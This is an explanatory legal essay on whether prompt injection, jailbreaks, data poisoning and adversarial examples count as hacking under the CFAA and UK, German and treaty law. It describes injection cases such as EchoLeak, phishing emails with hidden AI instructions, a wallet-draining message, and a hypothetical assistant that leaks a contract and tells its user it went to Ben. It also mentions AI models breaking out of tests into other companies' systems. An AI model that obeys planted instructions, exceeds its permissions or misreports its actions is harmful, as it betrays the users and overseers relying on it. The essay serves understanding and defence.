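# Hacking and adequate security when AI systems can be tricked: legal standards and the equivalents of encryption and phishing training

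## What does it mean to trick an AI system instead of breaking into it?

In everyday speech and in most statutes, hacking means breaking into a computer. The intruder gets past a control that should have kept them out, for example by guessing a password or exploiting a bug. Systems built on machine learning can also be tricked. They act on their input, so someone who supplies part of it can sometimes steer them without getting past any control. Researchers have put stickers on a road sign and caused image-recognition software of the kind that guides driverless cars to identify it as a different sign. Others have shown that a single email could make an AI office assistant disclose its user's files.

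Anti-hacking laws, which punish intruders, and security laws, which require companies to take precautions against them, both developed around break-ins. What happens inside the AI system matters a good deal to whether anti-hacking laws apply to a person who only supplied misleading words, and whether security laws apply to a company whose product followed those words.

### One stream of text

A large language model (a model, for short) is a program, trained on text, that continues or answers the text it receives. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes which token is likely to come next based on the tokens so far, adds that token to the sequence and starts again.

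A product built on an AI model gives the model text from several sources. The developer's instructions, called the system prompt, come first, followed by the user's request. The system prompt might tell the model to answer politely and keep to company business. If the request concerns a web page, a report or an email, the software fetches it and adds its text. A person would see three separate documents written by people with very different authority, but the model receives one sequence. "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," the programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

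Developers can mark where the email begins and ends and warn the model to ignore any orders inside it. These marks and warnings are tokens in the same sequence as the email. They usually make the intended response more likely, but they can't guarantee it, because the model has no separate channel for binding instructions from the developer. No one would want a model that ignored all instructions in what it reads. As Willison points out, these programs are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language.

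A model on its own only produces text, so the worst result of a bad instruction is a bad answer. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as email, a browser or a payment system, through software that runs a search, opens a file or sends a message when the model's output calls for it. Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI agent security* that once a model has someone's mail, calendar and the power to act, its mistakes "stop being embarrassing" and become exploitable. With each added connection, a mistake in one system can also cause a leak or a payment in another.

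### The kinds of trickery

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. The OECD's incident summary *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (May 2026) describes a case in which someone sent a coded message over the social network X to two public AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot. The agents then transferred cryptocurrency tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet. The summary attributes the loss to how the agents interpreted the message rather than to a flaw in the code that governs the tokens.

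In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, and needs no access to the system. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published an example in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, imagines recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

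Web pages can carry such text as easily as CVs. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a site's owner, its contributors and outside adversaries can all embed instructions there, and that earlier work had mostly demonstrated the attack under controlled conditions. Google and the security firm Forcepoint have since found such instructions on live sites, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They included many pranks and some harmless guidance, such as a request that visiting models write like a bird, but also attempts to manipulate search results, steal credentials and delete users' files. These attempts can succeed only if a model with the right tools reads the instructions and complies.

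A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. People often confuse this with prompt injection, a term Willison coined and would reserve for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text. He classes attacks typed straight into the model as jailbreaking, though common usage also counts them as prompt injection. He writes that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking conclude that the problem belongs to the model's vendor and ignore it. The useful difference is who gets hurt. A jailbreaking user gets the forbidden output they wanted, while the victim of an indirect injection is usually a user who asked for something ordinary.

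Three other attacks are older than today's language models. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) described them for lawyers, with examples that are still useful.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model misread it. Work from 2013 showed that changing a few pixels in the right way could make an image classifier give the wrong label, though a person would see no difference. Three of the essay's five authors helped show that an altered stop sign could pass for a speed limit sign. The trick might still fail against a car, since its other sensors may detect the sign correctly. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can often prepare the input on a similar one, though the distortion is then more visible.

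Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. If an attacker labels every rabbit in the training pictures as a dog, the finished model will classify rabbits as dogs. A subtler attack makes the model misclassify only rabbits with a certain patch of hair, and ordinary testing may never reveal the error.

An attacker can also get information out of a model by extracting its training data. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word has learned from what its owner typed, so an attacker might recover a social security number or a private message from it. In the version Calo and colleagues described, the attacker first needs a full copy of the model.

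### The redirected document

A simple example illustrates most of the legal and technical difficulty. Anna's company has given her an AI assistant with access to her mailbox and files. She asks it to send the draft contract to her colleague Ben. The assistant searches her mail for Ben's address and the latest messages about the contract. The search also returns an email that a stranger sent that morning, which contains a sentence written for the assistant saying that documents for Ben should now go to a different address. The assistant sends the contract to that address and tells Anna that the draft has gone to Ben.

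| What happened | Who did it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| An email went to Anna | The attacker | Anyone may write to her address |
| A request to send Ben the contract | Anna | She may share it with him |
| A search of the mailbox, including the attacker's email | The assistant | Anna's company gave it access |
| The contract was opened | The assistant | The same access covers it |
| The contract went to the attacker's address | The assistant | It may send mail for Anna; nobody agreed to this recipient |

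The attacker never logged in, guessed a password or touched the file. The mail server and the file store checked whether the assistant had permission to read, open and send, and correctly found that it did. But Anna had not consented to this particular recipient, and the system had no record of her consent to check the action against. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a newspaper column on AI and law, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) likewise argues that attackers can misuse accounts and permissions that a company validly gave its agent, and that a correct login does not guarantee that the task is legitimate.

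Real emails now come close to this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. Each message carried an ordinary lure for the human recipient, a password-protected attachment, and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's inbox summary might present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text told the summarising model to add a false priority item that changed a supplier's payment details. In both cases a person still had to take the last step, by opening the attachment or making the payment, whereas Anna's assistant took it for her. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

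### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw security engineers have known about for nearly thirty years, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly built website inserts whatever a visitor types, such as a surname, directly into a SQL command. If the visitor types SQL instead, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or change everything stored there.

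Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database engine determines what the command is without consulting the text, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. David C's post accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but argues that the comparison misleads people. Parameterised queries work because a database treats commands and data as different things, whereas inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". A model therefore has no separate blank in which to put an email.

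Anna's case suggests a further difficulty that better syntax alone would not remove. She wants the assistant to take guidance from her mail. If Ben himself had written that morning to say that his address had changed, the assistant would have been right to send the contract to the new address. The genuine notice and the forged one could be identical word for word. They differ in who wrote them and whether that person had any say over where the contract goes, and a model that works from the wording cannot reliably determine either.

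Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by running a detector over incoming content, training the model to give its proper instructions priority, or marking the untrusted part of the text. David C describes all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that lacks one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

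He presents that as a judgement about current models. Adir Gruss, whose company found the EchoLeak flaw described below, thinks a redesign could separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly, either in the models or in the applications around them. Google, which sells its own mailbox assistant, seems closer to the NCSC's view. Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". No one has yet offered a remedy for models that is as complete and easy to apply as the parameterised query is for SQL injection. This makes blame harder to assign, because a company that leaves SQL injection in its website today has skipped a known fix, but it is harder to say what a company has skipped when its assistant follows a planted sentence.

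David C proposes replacing the SQL comparison with an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. A deputy is a program with more privileges than the people who make requests of it, and it becomes confused when one of them gets it to use those privileges on their behalf. Anna's assistant fits this description. The attacker could not open the contract but the assistant could, and the attacker's sentence got the assistant to use its access for the attacker. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because the risk remains however carefully they build it. He advises designers to assume that an attacker who gets the model to read their text can use any tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with conventional software that the text cannot influence. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system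 may be a poor use for a model.

AI agents also have flaws that can be repaired. Constantin describes one in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant made by the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start the assistant's built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail and calendar, because the software never checked whether the click was real. Exploiting this flaw did not require tricking the model, and adding that check would fix it. A single product can therefore have both a conventional software bug and a model that can be tricked, and an attacker may use either.

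### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of an injection by email concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot works and found a flaw they named EchoLeak. Goldman (2025) broke the story that June in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. Copilot would come across the email while handling the user's mail and follow the instructions. It would collect sensitive material from the user's files, pass it to the attacker, and then conceal where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click anything or even open the email.

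Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists the sources the assistant could draw from: the user's mailbox, stored files, internal company sites and Teams chat history. Copilot's permission model worked as intended, confining each user to their own files, but it offered no protection because the data left through an assistant acting with the user's own permissions. Aim called the flaw a "scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside had led the model to data that the text's author had no right to see.

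Microsoft had foreseen attacks of this kind and built several defences, including a classifier meant to catch injected instructions. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe how the exploit got past each defence in turn, and they treat it as proof that prompt injection is a practical and severe weakness in products on the market. Some of the defences that failed were conventional, such as the rules on links and images. The attack therefore combined trickery, which got the instructions obeyed, with gaps in ordinary web security, which let the data out.

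Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. A first fix came in April, but further problems surfaced in May, and Aim waited to go public until Microsoft had dealt with those too. Gruss called five months very long for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since Microsoft's teams first had to learn about it. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and no exploitation is publicly known, so EchoLeak shows only what an attacker could have taken from a widely used product.

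That record, in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), also shows that the vocabulary of break-ins fits the attack awkwardly. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's database gave it 7.5. Both scored the attack as needing no privileges and no action by the user. Microsoft wrote that the flaw "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The attacker had no right to the information, but only sent an email, which anyone may do.

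### The lethal trifecta

EchoLeak was new in needing no click, but Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A few days later he published a rule of thumb that many engineers now use. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta.

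Anna's assistant has all three. The contract is private, strangers can write to the mailbox, and the assistant can send mail to any address. If any one were missing, this theft would fail. For example, an assistant that could write only to colleagues inside the company could not have sent the contract to the attacker. Willison observes that vendors have generally fixed such flaws by closing the route through which data escaped, leaving the model as easy to mislead as before. His list of affected products begins with ChatGPT in April 2023 and includes assistants from Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic.

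A vendor can close the routes in its own product but not those in combinations of tools that users assemble. Someone might connect one tool that reads private files, a second that fetches web pages and a third that posts messages. Each may be harmless alone. Sometimes a single tool is enough. A connector for GitHub, the site where programmers share code, could read comments that anyone can write, open private projects and publish changes. It is hard to say whose security failed in arrangements like these, since no single company chose the combination.

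The trifecta is a rule about stolen data, so it does not cover every harm that trickery can cause. The agents in the wallet case gave away tokens without disclosing any secret. The invoice with the false payment details needed no outward channel, because an employee would have sent the money. The risk of harms like these depends on what the agent can do or cause others to do, regardless of what it can leak.

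### The question of 2018

About four years before prompt injection had a name, Calo and colleagues, lawyers and computer scientists at the University of Washington, asked whether tricking a machine-learning system counts as hacking. They discussed stop signs and face recognition, and acknowledged that most of the attacks were still academic demonstrations, but one of their hypothetical cases is close to Anna's. A violent man buys a television advertisement and hides in it a sound that no listener would recognise as meaningful. The voice assistant in his former partner's home interprets the sound as a command and publishes her location. He hasn't broken into anything, since the assistant received the command through the channel its makers provided for commands.

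They expected three kinds of harm if the law kept treating hacking as a break-in while attackers turned to trickery. The first was that the law would fail to cover some crimes. Suppose the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a rival's plant, and someone is hurt when one of the rival's cars drives through one. If he had broken into the car's software for the same purpose, the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), would almost certainly apply. They could argue either way about whether it covers defacing the sign. Stretching the statute to cover him would also be risky, because the same reasoning might apply to a person who wears make-up to avoid face recognition.

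They also worried about companies' incentives. US regulators expect firms to take reasonable measures against hacking and have brought cases against those that did not. If being easy to trick does not count as poor security, a firm has less reason to spend money making its product harder to trick, even when a trick would expose the same data as a break-in.

The last concern was that the law could discourage research. Outsiders find many of these weaknesses by attacking real systems, as Aim did with Copilot. A researcher who cannot tell whether such a test breaks federal law may decide not to run it, and a company that wants to avoid embarrassment may threaten to sue. The public would then learn less about unsafe or biased products, since this kind of testing reveals both.

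Calo and colleagues saw that these worries conflict. They wanted prosecutors to read hacking narrowly and regulators to hold products to a demanding standard. They answered that prosecutors and regulators need not share a definition. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States, could treat weak resistance to known tricks as unfair "without committing to the idea that tricking is hacking".

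## Does anti-hacking law cover tricking an AI system?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lists things a person must not do to a computer, without using the word "hacking". To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove every element of at least one of these offences. Three offences in Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*) could apply to the stranger who emailed Anna's assistant.

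| Provision | What the defendant did | What had to follow |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access | Obtained information from a protected computer |
| (a)(4) | Accessed a protected computer in either of those ways, knowingly and with intent to defraud | Furthered the fraud and obtained something of value |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Intentionally caused damage, without authorization, to a protected computer |

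A "protected computer" is in practice any computer connected to the internet, so lawyers rarely argue about that element. "Damage" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

A first offence under (a)(2)(C) carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the defendant acted for financial gain, to further another crime or civil wrong, or to get information worth more than $5,000. Victims can also sue the violator if they meet certain conditions, such as $5,000 of loss within a year. They can't use the CFAA to sue over negligent software design, so Anna's company would need another law to sue the assistant's maker for selling a product that was easy to trick.

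### Van Buren and the closed gate

Much of the argument about AI concerns the phrase "exceeds authorized access". It covers someone who is allowed to use a computer but uses it to obtain or alter information there that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The courts used to disagree about what this meant. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that were willing to convict people for using their access for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service. Three others required the person to get past a technical restriction.

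The Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) resolved most of that disagreement. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 to search a police database for a licence plate, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, but the Court held that he had not exceeded it.

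Justice Barrett's majority opinion relies heavily on the word "so". She took it to refer to the method already mentioned, using a computer that the person is allowed to access. Someone whose account covers Folder Y but not Folder X therefore commits no offence by opening Y for a bad reason, but does commit one by getting into X, even if they could have picked up a paper copy down the hall. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular part of it.

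According to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025), the ruling means in practice that people with some access to a system are not liable for using it in ways the owner dislikes. But the Court never defined what counts as a gate. A commentary in Lawfare welcomed the ruling for treating the CFAA as a trespass statute, and noted that one footnote hints that the test may be authentication (checking who the user is), while another leaves the point open. In *Do We Even Need the Computer Fraud & Abuse Act (CFAA)?*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that the majority declined in that second footnote to decide whether only technical limits count or whether contracts and policies can also close a gate.

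### Who entered Anna's files?

The attacker wanted the contract and obtained it from a protected computer, which satisfies those parts of (a)(2)(C). Access is harder to establish, because the attacker's only direct act was to send an email to an address that accepts mail from anyone. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) tests several kinds of prompt injection against (a)(2)(C) and the damage offences in (a)(5). In one case it uses, a union had bombarded the company Pulte Homes with messages, including emails. The appeals court let a claim about damage go ahead but dismissed the claims that depended on unauthorized access, because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to email it.

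The assistant did enter the file store, but it had permission to. Khanna, a Cornell undergraduate, concludes in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the law therefore has a gap for indirect injection. The person who plants the text never passes through an access control, while the agent is authorized to pass through every one and can't supply the intent that the offence requires. Albert and colleagues also think liability is much less likely for indirect injection than for direct, because an innocent user's software accesses the system without that user's knowledge.

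Khanna's gap exists only if a court looks at the attacker and the assistant separately. If the court treated the assistant as the attacker's instrument, the attacker would be an outsider who had entered a private file store without permission. *Van Buren* would be little help to the attacker, because it protects people who misuse access they already have. Albert and colleagues discuss a similar theory, with the innocent party as a conduit, for attackers who plant text in a model's training data. They call the theory novel and are unsure that a court would accept it.

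A general rule of federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), supports the same conclusion. A person who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as though they had done it. The intent that counts is then the attacker's, which would answer Khanna's point that software has none. But the rule most obviously applies to someone who acts through an unwitting person, and a defendant would argue that a court was stretching the law twice, by treating an email as an entry and a program as a go-between.

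The defence can also appeal to intuition. Albert and colleagues imagine a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Security professionals call this social engineering, and its legal risk rarely comes from the CFAA. Someone who phones a clerk and persuades them to post a file has committed some kind of wrong, but few people would say the caller had entered the filing room. Anna's attacker is in much the same position, except that the attacker tricked a program rather than a person.

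The fraud offence in (a)(4) requires the same unauthorized access as (a)(2)(C), so that problem remains even though the attacker lied about where Ben's documents should go and the contract may well be worth something.

### Is a sentence a command, and is a leak damage?

Prosecutors don't have to prove access under (a)(5)(A), so that provision looks better suited to trickery. The email was information in the everyday sense, and it worked on the assistant as a command. A planted sentence also fits the reading in a 2023 ruling cited by Albert and colleagues, in which a federal court used dictionary definitions to interpret the statute's list as covering "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

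Another judge was more cautious in a 2008 case, in which the Massachusetts transit authority tried to stop some students from giving a talk about how to ride the subway free. The authority argued that the talk would be a transmission of information that damaged its computers. At a hearing, the judge remarked that the statute lists "information" beside "program", "code" and "command", so the word probably means something similarly technical. The case settled before he wrote an opinion. A defendant could add a free-speech argument, since "ignore your instructions" is plain English and courts often read a statute narrowly to avoid punishing speech. Prosecutors would reply that a sentence sent to make a machine act is more like code than like an opinion. Albert and colleagues consider both positions arguable.

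They also ask who transmits an indirect injection, since an innocent user's software passes it to the model. This is a bigger problem for text on a web page, which is sent only when somebody visits the page, than for an email addressed to Anna.

The charge would still fail in Anna's case, because there was no damage. Security engineers usually aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the statutory definition of damage leaves out confidentiality. Anna's contract is still in her files, complete and usable, and courts have generally held that copying or disclosing information does not count as damage. The charge would fit much better if the email had got the assistant to delete the contract. The court in the Pulte Homes case held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound system or reduces the owner's ability to use it. Deleting a file meets that test, whether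 it is done by a virus or by an assistant following a sentence in an email.

Some injections do lasting harm to the AI system, for example by corrupting an assistant's stored memory so that it gives other users false answers. Albert and colleagues think these could well count as damage, though it may be hard to prove that the attacker's text caused the change rather than something the model had learned elsewhere. They also suggest that the cost of responding to a leak could support a charge under (a)(5)(C), a lesser offence, without any damage. This is less convincing, because the provision requires unauthorized access that causes "damage and loss".

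One could also try to hold the agent's operator responsible. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) raised this possibility after AI models broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and into other companies' systems. It cites (a)(5)(B), which punishes recklessly causing damage, and suggests that a company could be liable if it deliberately disables an agent's guardrails while leaving it connected to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access itself must be intentional and unauthorized, and Anna's company intended its assistant to read only the company's own mail and files.

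### Has a jailbreaker gone anywhere?

In a jailbreak, the user types the text directly, without a go-between, and normally has permission to use the model. If the user had got past a login page to reach it, the gate would have been down, and Albert and colleagues think that obtaining almost any information would then breach (a)(2)(C). It is harder to say whether the law covers a paying customer who gets a chatbot to write malicious code that its developer trained it to refuse.

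In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that this customer is a criminal too. He says every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly bypasses that code has passed through a closed gate. He thinks it makes little difference whether the information was already stored or the model generated it on the spot. The wording of a prompt can also prove intent. For example, researchers have defeated refusals by adding a string of apparently meaningless letters and symbols to a request, which a user wouldn't type by accident.

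Albert and colleagues think the central question *Van Buren* leaves for AI is what counts as an "area" of a language model. If the prompt box is one area and the model behind it another, a prompt that draws out forbidden material may exceed authorized access. If they are a single area, the customer stayed within the part they paid to use. The opinion's wording supports both readings. It describes access as entering part of a system, which favours the customer, but it also refers to obtaining information from areas that are off limits, and a prosecutor could argue that forbidden output qualifies however the customer got it. Albert and colleagues find the case for liability reasonable but not definitive.

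How the restriction works should matter to the legal question. Kilovaty calls it hard-coded, but a model's refusals come largely from training. The same network computes both the refusal and the forbidden answer, and there is no store of forbidden answers with code blocking access to it. Some products also run a separate filter over prompts or outputs. Kilovaty's argument is stronger against someone who defeats a filter, because a filter is a program that blocks things. Even then, the definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information "in the computer", and a program that the model has just written does not fit that description easily.

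Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, expect the CFAA to give AI companies little help in enforcing their terms of use. They would prefer that legislators decide which uses of AI are unlawful, rather than leaving this to each company's private terms. They also observed that no developer had yet gone to court to enforce its terms on use, though developers had suspended some accounts.

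Their doubts seem justified for an ordinary jailbreak. A customer who asks a chatbot for something its developer forbids is much like a sergeant who runs a search his department forbids, because both misuse access they already have. Kilovaty's reading would also cover people whom few would call hackers. In a 2024 court filing, OpenAI complained that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts while gathering evidence for its copyright suit.

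Kilovaty is aware of that danger. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty 2025) describes the offence in its abstract as exceeding authorization, where the earlier article had called it access without authorization, and offers ways to confine prosecution to a limited set of harmful injections. This would be a sensible policy, but the statute gives prosecutors little basis for it. It grades (a)(2) offences partly by the value of the information, which might be nothing for a bomb recipe, and never by how dangerous the information is, as Kilovaty points out.

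A prosecutor has a stronger case when someone extracts a system prompt. The developer wrote the prompt in advance and often wants it kept secret, so it is clearly information in the computer. But the developer also placed it in the same sequence as the user's words, sometimes protected only by a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. A judge might convict if the test is whether the text was off limits, but not if the test requires an entry, because there was none. The medical AI company OpenEvidence has sued competitors over this kind of extraction. However a court decides the access question, (a)(5)(A) should not apply, because reading the prompt leaves it intact.

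### SQL injection and speed bumps

Kilovaty also sees a strong case for treating prompt injections like SQL injections, which Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, has called "unauthorized and illegal". In a passage Khanna quotes, Kerr reasons that SQL injection is contrary to what the software is for and violates shared norms about the proper way to get information from a server.

David C objected to this comparison on engineering grounds, but a lawyer would object for a different reason. Someone who uses SQL injection to steal data sends a command over their own connection and gets back records the site was withholding from them. A jailbreaker gets newly written text, which usually contains nobody's records. Anna's attacker did get a private stored document, but had no connection to the file store, and her assistant retrieved it. System prompt extraction, one of the less harmful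 kinds of trickery, is the closest match because the user acts directly and gets text that already existed.

According to Kilovaty, Kerr would treat bypassing code as a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". Kilovaty admits that this test is hard to apply to AI, since it is unclear how strong a model's restrictions would have to be. Most models' restrictions would fail a test based on strength alone, because people keep finding wordings that get through. But the test can't depend on strength alone, because Kerr regards SQL injection as illegal even though a website open to it is also badly defended.

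A more useful question may be what the barrier checks. A password prompt checks who someone is, so a stranger can't get in by rewording a wrong password. A model's refusal depends mostly on what the request looks like, so the same person may be refused one moment and helped the next. If the *Van Buren* footnote on authentication means what the Lawfare commentary suspects, such a refusal is a speed bump. By that standard, the login that protects Anna's file store is a real barrier, and her attacker obtained something from behind it.

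### Road signs, make-up and a poker machine

Most of these arguments appeared in some form in 2018, when Calo and colleagues applied the CFAA to five hypothetical cases and found arguments on both sides of each.

| Case | For liability | Against liability |
|---|---|---|
| A television advertisement hides a command that makes a woman's voice assistant publish her location | The sound transmits a command to her device | Voice control is an authorized way in, and the harm is to a person |
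| The founder of a driverless-car firm defaces stop signs near a rival's plant, and a car crashes | The sign transmits false information to the car and endangers the public | Changing the scenery is not sending code |
| A shoplifter wears make-up that defeats a shop's face recognition | She misleads a detector just as the founder does | She has a right to make up her own face |
| Teenagers rate skateboarding pictures as "risk averse" to poison a credit-scoring model, and one of them gets a loan and defaults | They plant a hidden flaw in the system | They supplied ratings, as the company had invited them to |
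| An employee reconstructs patients' data from a model that helps doctors choose drug doses | The company never meant the data to come out | The employee was allowed to query the model |

In the advertisement case, they suggest that physical violence by the woman's former partner would satisfy the statute's damage requirement. That is doubtful, because the statute lists physical injury among the harms that can increase a sentence or support a lawsuit, but defines damage as impairment of data, a program, a system or information. *Van Buren* further weakens the argument. The majority described the statutory definitions of damage and loss as focused on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, and a voice assistant that publishes an address on command still works.

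Specialists disagree about the stop sign. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) treats this type of attack on a driverless car as transmitting code that damages a computer. Two years later, Siva Kumar and colleagues doubted that misleading a classifier would violate either (a)(2) or (a)(5)(A), at least when a legitimate user of an online service does it. In one of their examples, noise added to an X-ray makes the software read an abnormal scan as normal. The software gives a wrong answer, but nobody has bypassed a barrier, and the system and its data are as complete and usable as before. The same reasoning seems to apply to the car, because its detector will still read the next unaltered sign correctly.

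A judge might convict the founder anyway. Calo and colleagues note that courts have read the CFAA broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, the defendant had jammed a city's emergency radio system, and the court accepted a radio signal as a transmission. The statute is stricter about certain government computers, so a similar ruling on road signs would strengthen their worry that a traveller who wears make-up to defeat airport cameras might be committing a federal crime. The statute also punishes attempts, which raises the question of whether someone who defaces a sign has attempted to attack every car that drives past, including those with human drivers.

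For the teenagers, they look to *United States v. Kane*. Kane found a software flaw in an electronic poker machine. Pressing buttons in a particular order made the machine register a win, and he made a lot of money that way. The court agreed with prosecutors that the machine was a protected computer, but it would not apply the CFAA to Kane because he had not circumvented any security. The decision is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

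*Kane* helps the defense of a jailbreaker, who, like Kane, uses the controls that a machine offers to the public in an order its makers did not expect. It helps Anna's attacker less, because a casino invites people to press the buttons on its poker machines, while Anna's company had invited strangers to write to her but never to operate her assistant.

*Van Buren* has changed the case of the employee with the dosing model most. It used to matter a good deal whether company policy forbade such queries. Now the issue is whether the training data is a separate area that the employee was shut out of, or only something they could work out from answers they were allowed to have. Siva Kumar and colleagues considered a similar attack, in which a customer copies a model by asking it many questions. They thought this probably didn't violate the statute on its narrow reading, which is broadly the one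 the Court later adopted.

### Laws against deceiving machines

What happened to Anna can be thought of as trespass, but the attacker told a lie and benefited from it, which is closer to fraud. Older fraud offences generally required a human victim who believed the lie, and several legal systems have since dealt with lies told to machines.

A person commits fraud under the UK's Fraud Act 2006 if they dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Under section 2(5), they can make the representation by submitting it in any form to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. An assistant that reads email is clearly such a system, and the offence does not require unauthorised access.

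The Act covers only gains or losses of money or other property, and English courts have not treated confidential information as property. An attacker who planned to sell Anna's contract would intend to make money, but one who only wanted to read it might not be guilty. The representation must also be a statement of some kind. The claim that Ben's documents now go to a new address is a false statement of fact, but an order to forward the file is not obviously a statement on its own, though a court might find that it implies one.

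Britain's anti-hacking statute, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, may cover planting an instruction for an AI system. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. That wording fits a planted instruction better than the American requirement that the defendant access the computer.

Germany added computer fraud to its criminal code as section 263a in 1986, because ordinary fraud there requires that a human be deceived. A person commits computer fraud by influencing the result of data processing in a way that damages someone else's assets, with the aim of gaining an unlawful financial benefit. The means can be incorrect programming, incorrect or incomplete data, unauthorized use of data, or any other unauthorized influence on the processing. To decide whether a use of data was unauthorized, German courts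 commonly ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a person in the machine's place, which comes close to making trickery itself the test. The message that emptied the Grok-linked wallet may qualify, since it influenced processing and caused a financial loss. Anna's company would also have to show a financial loss, and a leaked contract does not always cause one.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty to which the United States belongs, treats unauthorised access and computer fraud as separate offences. Article 2 requires countries to criminalise intentional access to the whole or any part of a computer system without right, but allows them to limit the offence to people who infringe security measures. A country that adopts this limit will have the same trouble with planted sentences as the CFAA. Article 8 covers anyone who intentionally and without right causes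 another person to lose property by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data, or by interfering with how a system functions, with the dishonest aim of gaining an economic benefit. It does not require unauthorised access. The American computer fraud offence, in (a)(4) of the CFAA, requires both fraud and unauthorised access.

American prosecutors can partly fill this gap with the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes to obtain money or property by deceit over electronic communications. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicts that they will add this charge in such cases. The Supreme Court has long accepted that a company's confidential business information can be property under the statute, so Anna's contract could qualify in the United States even though it might not in England. A defendant could still argue that no person was deceived. These fraud laws are little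 use against a jailbreaker who only wants a recipe, because nobody loses property.

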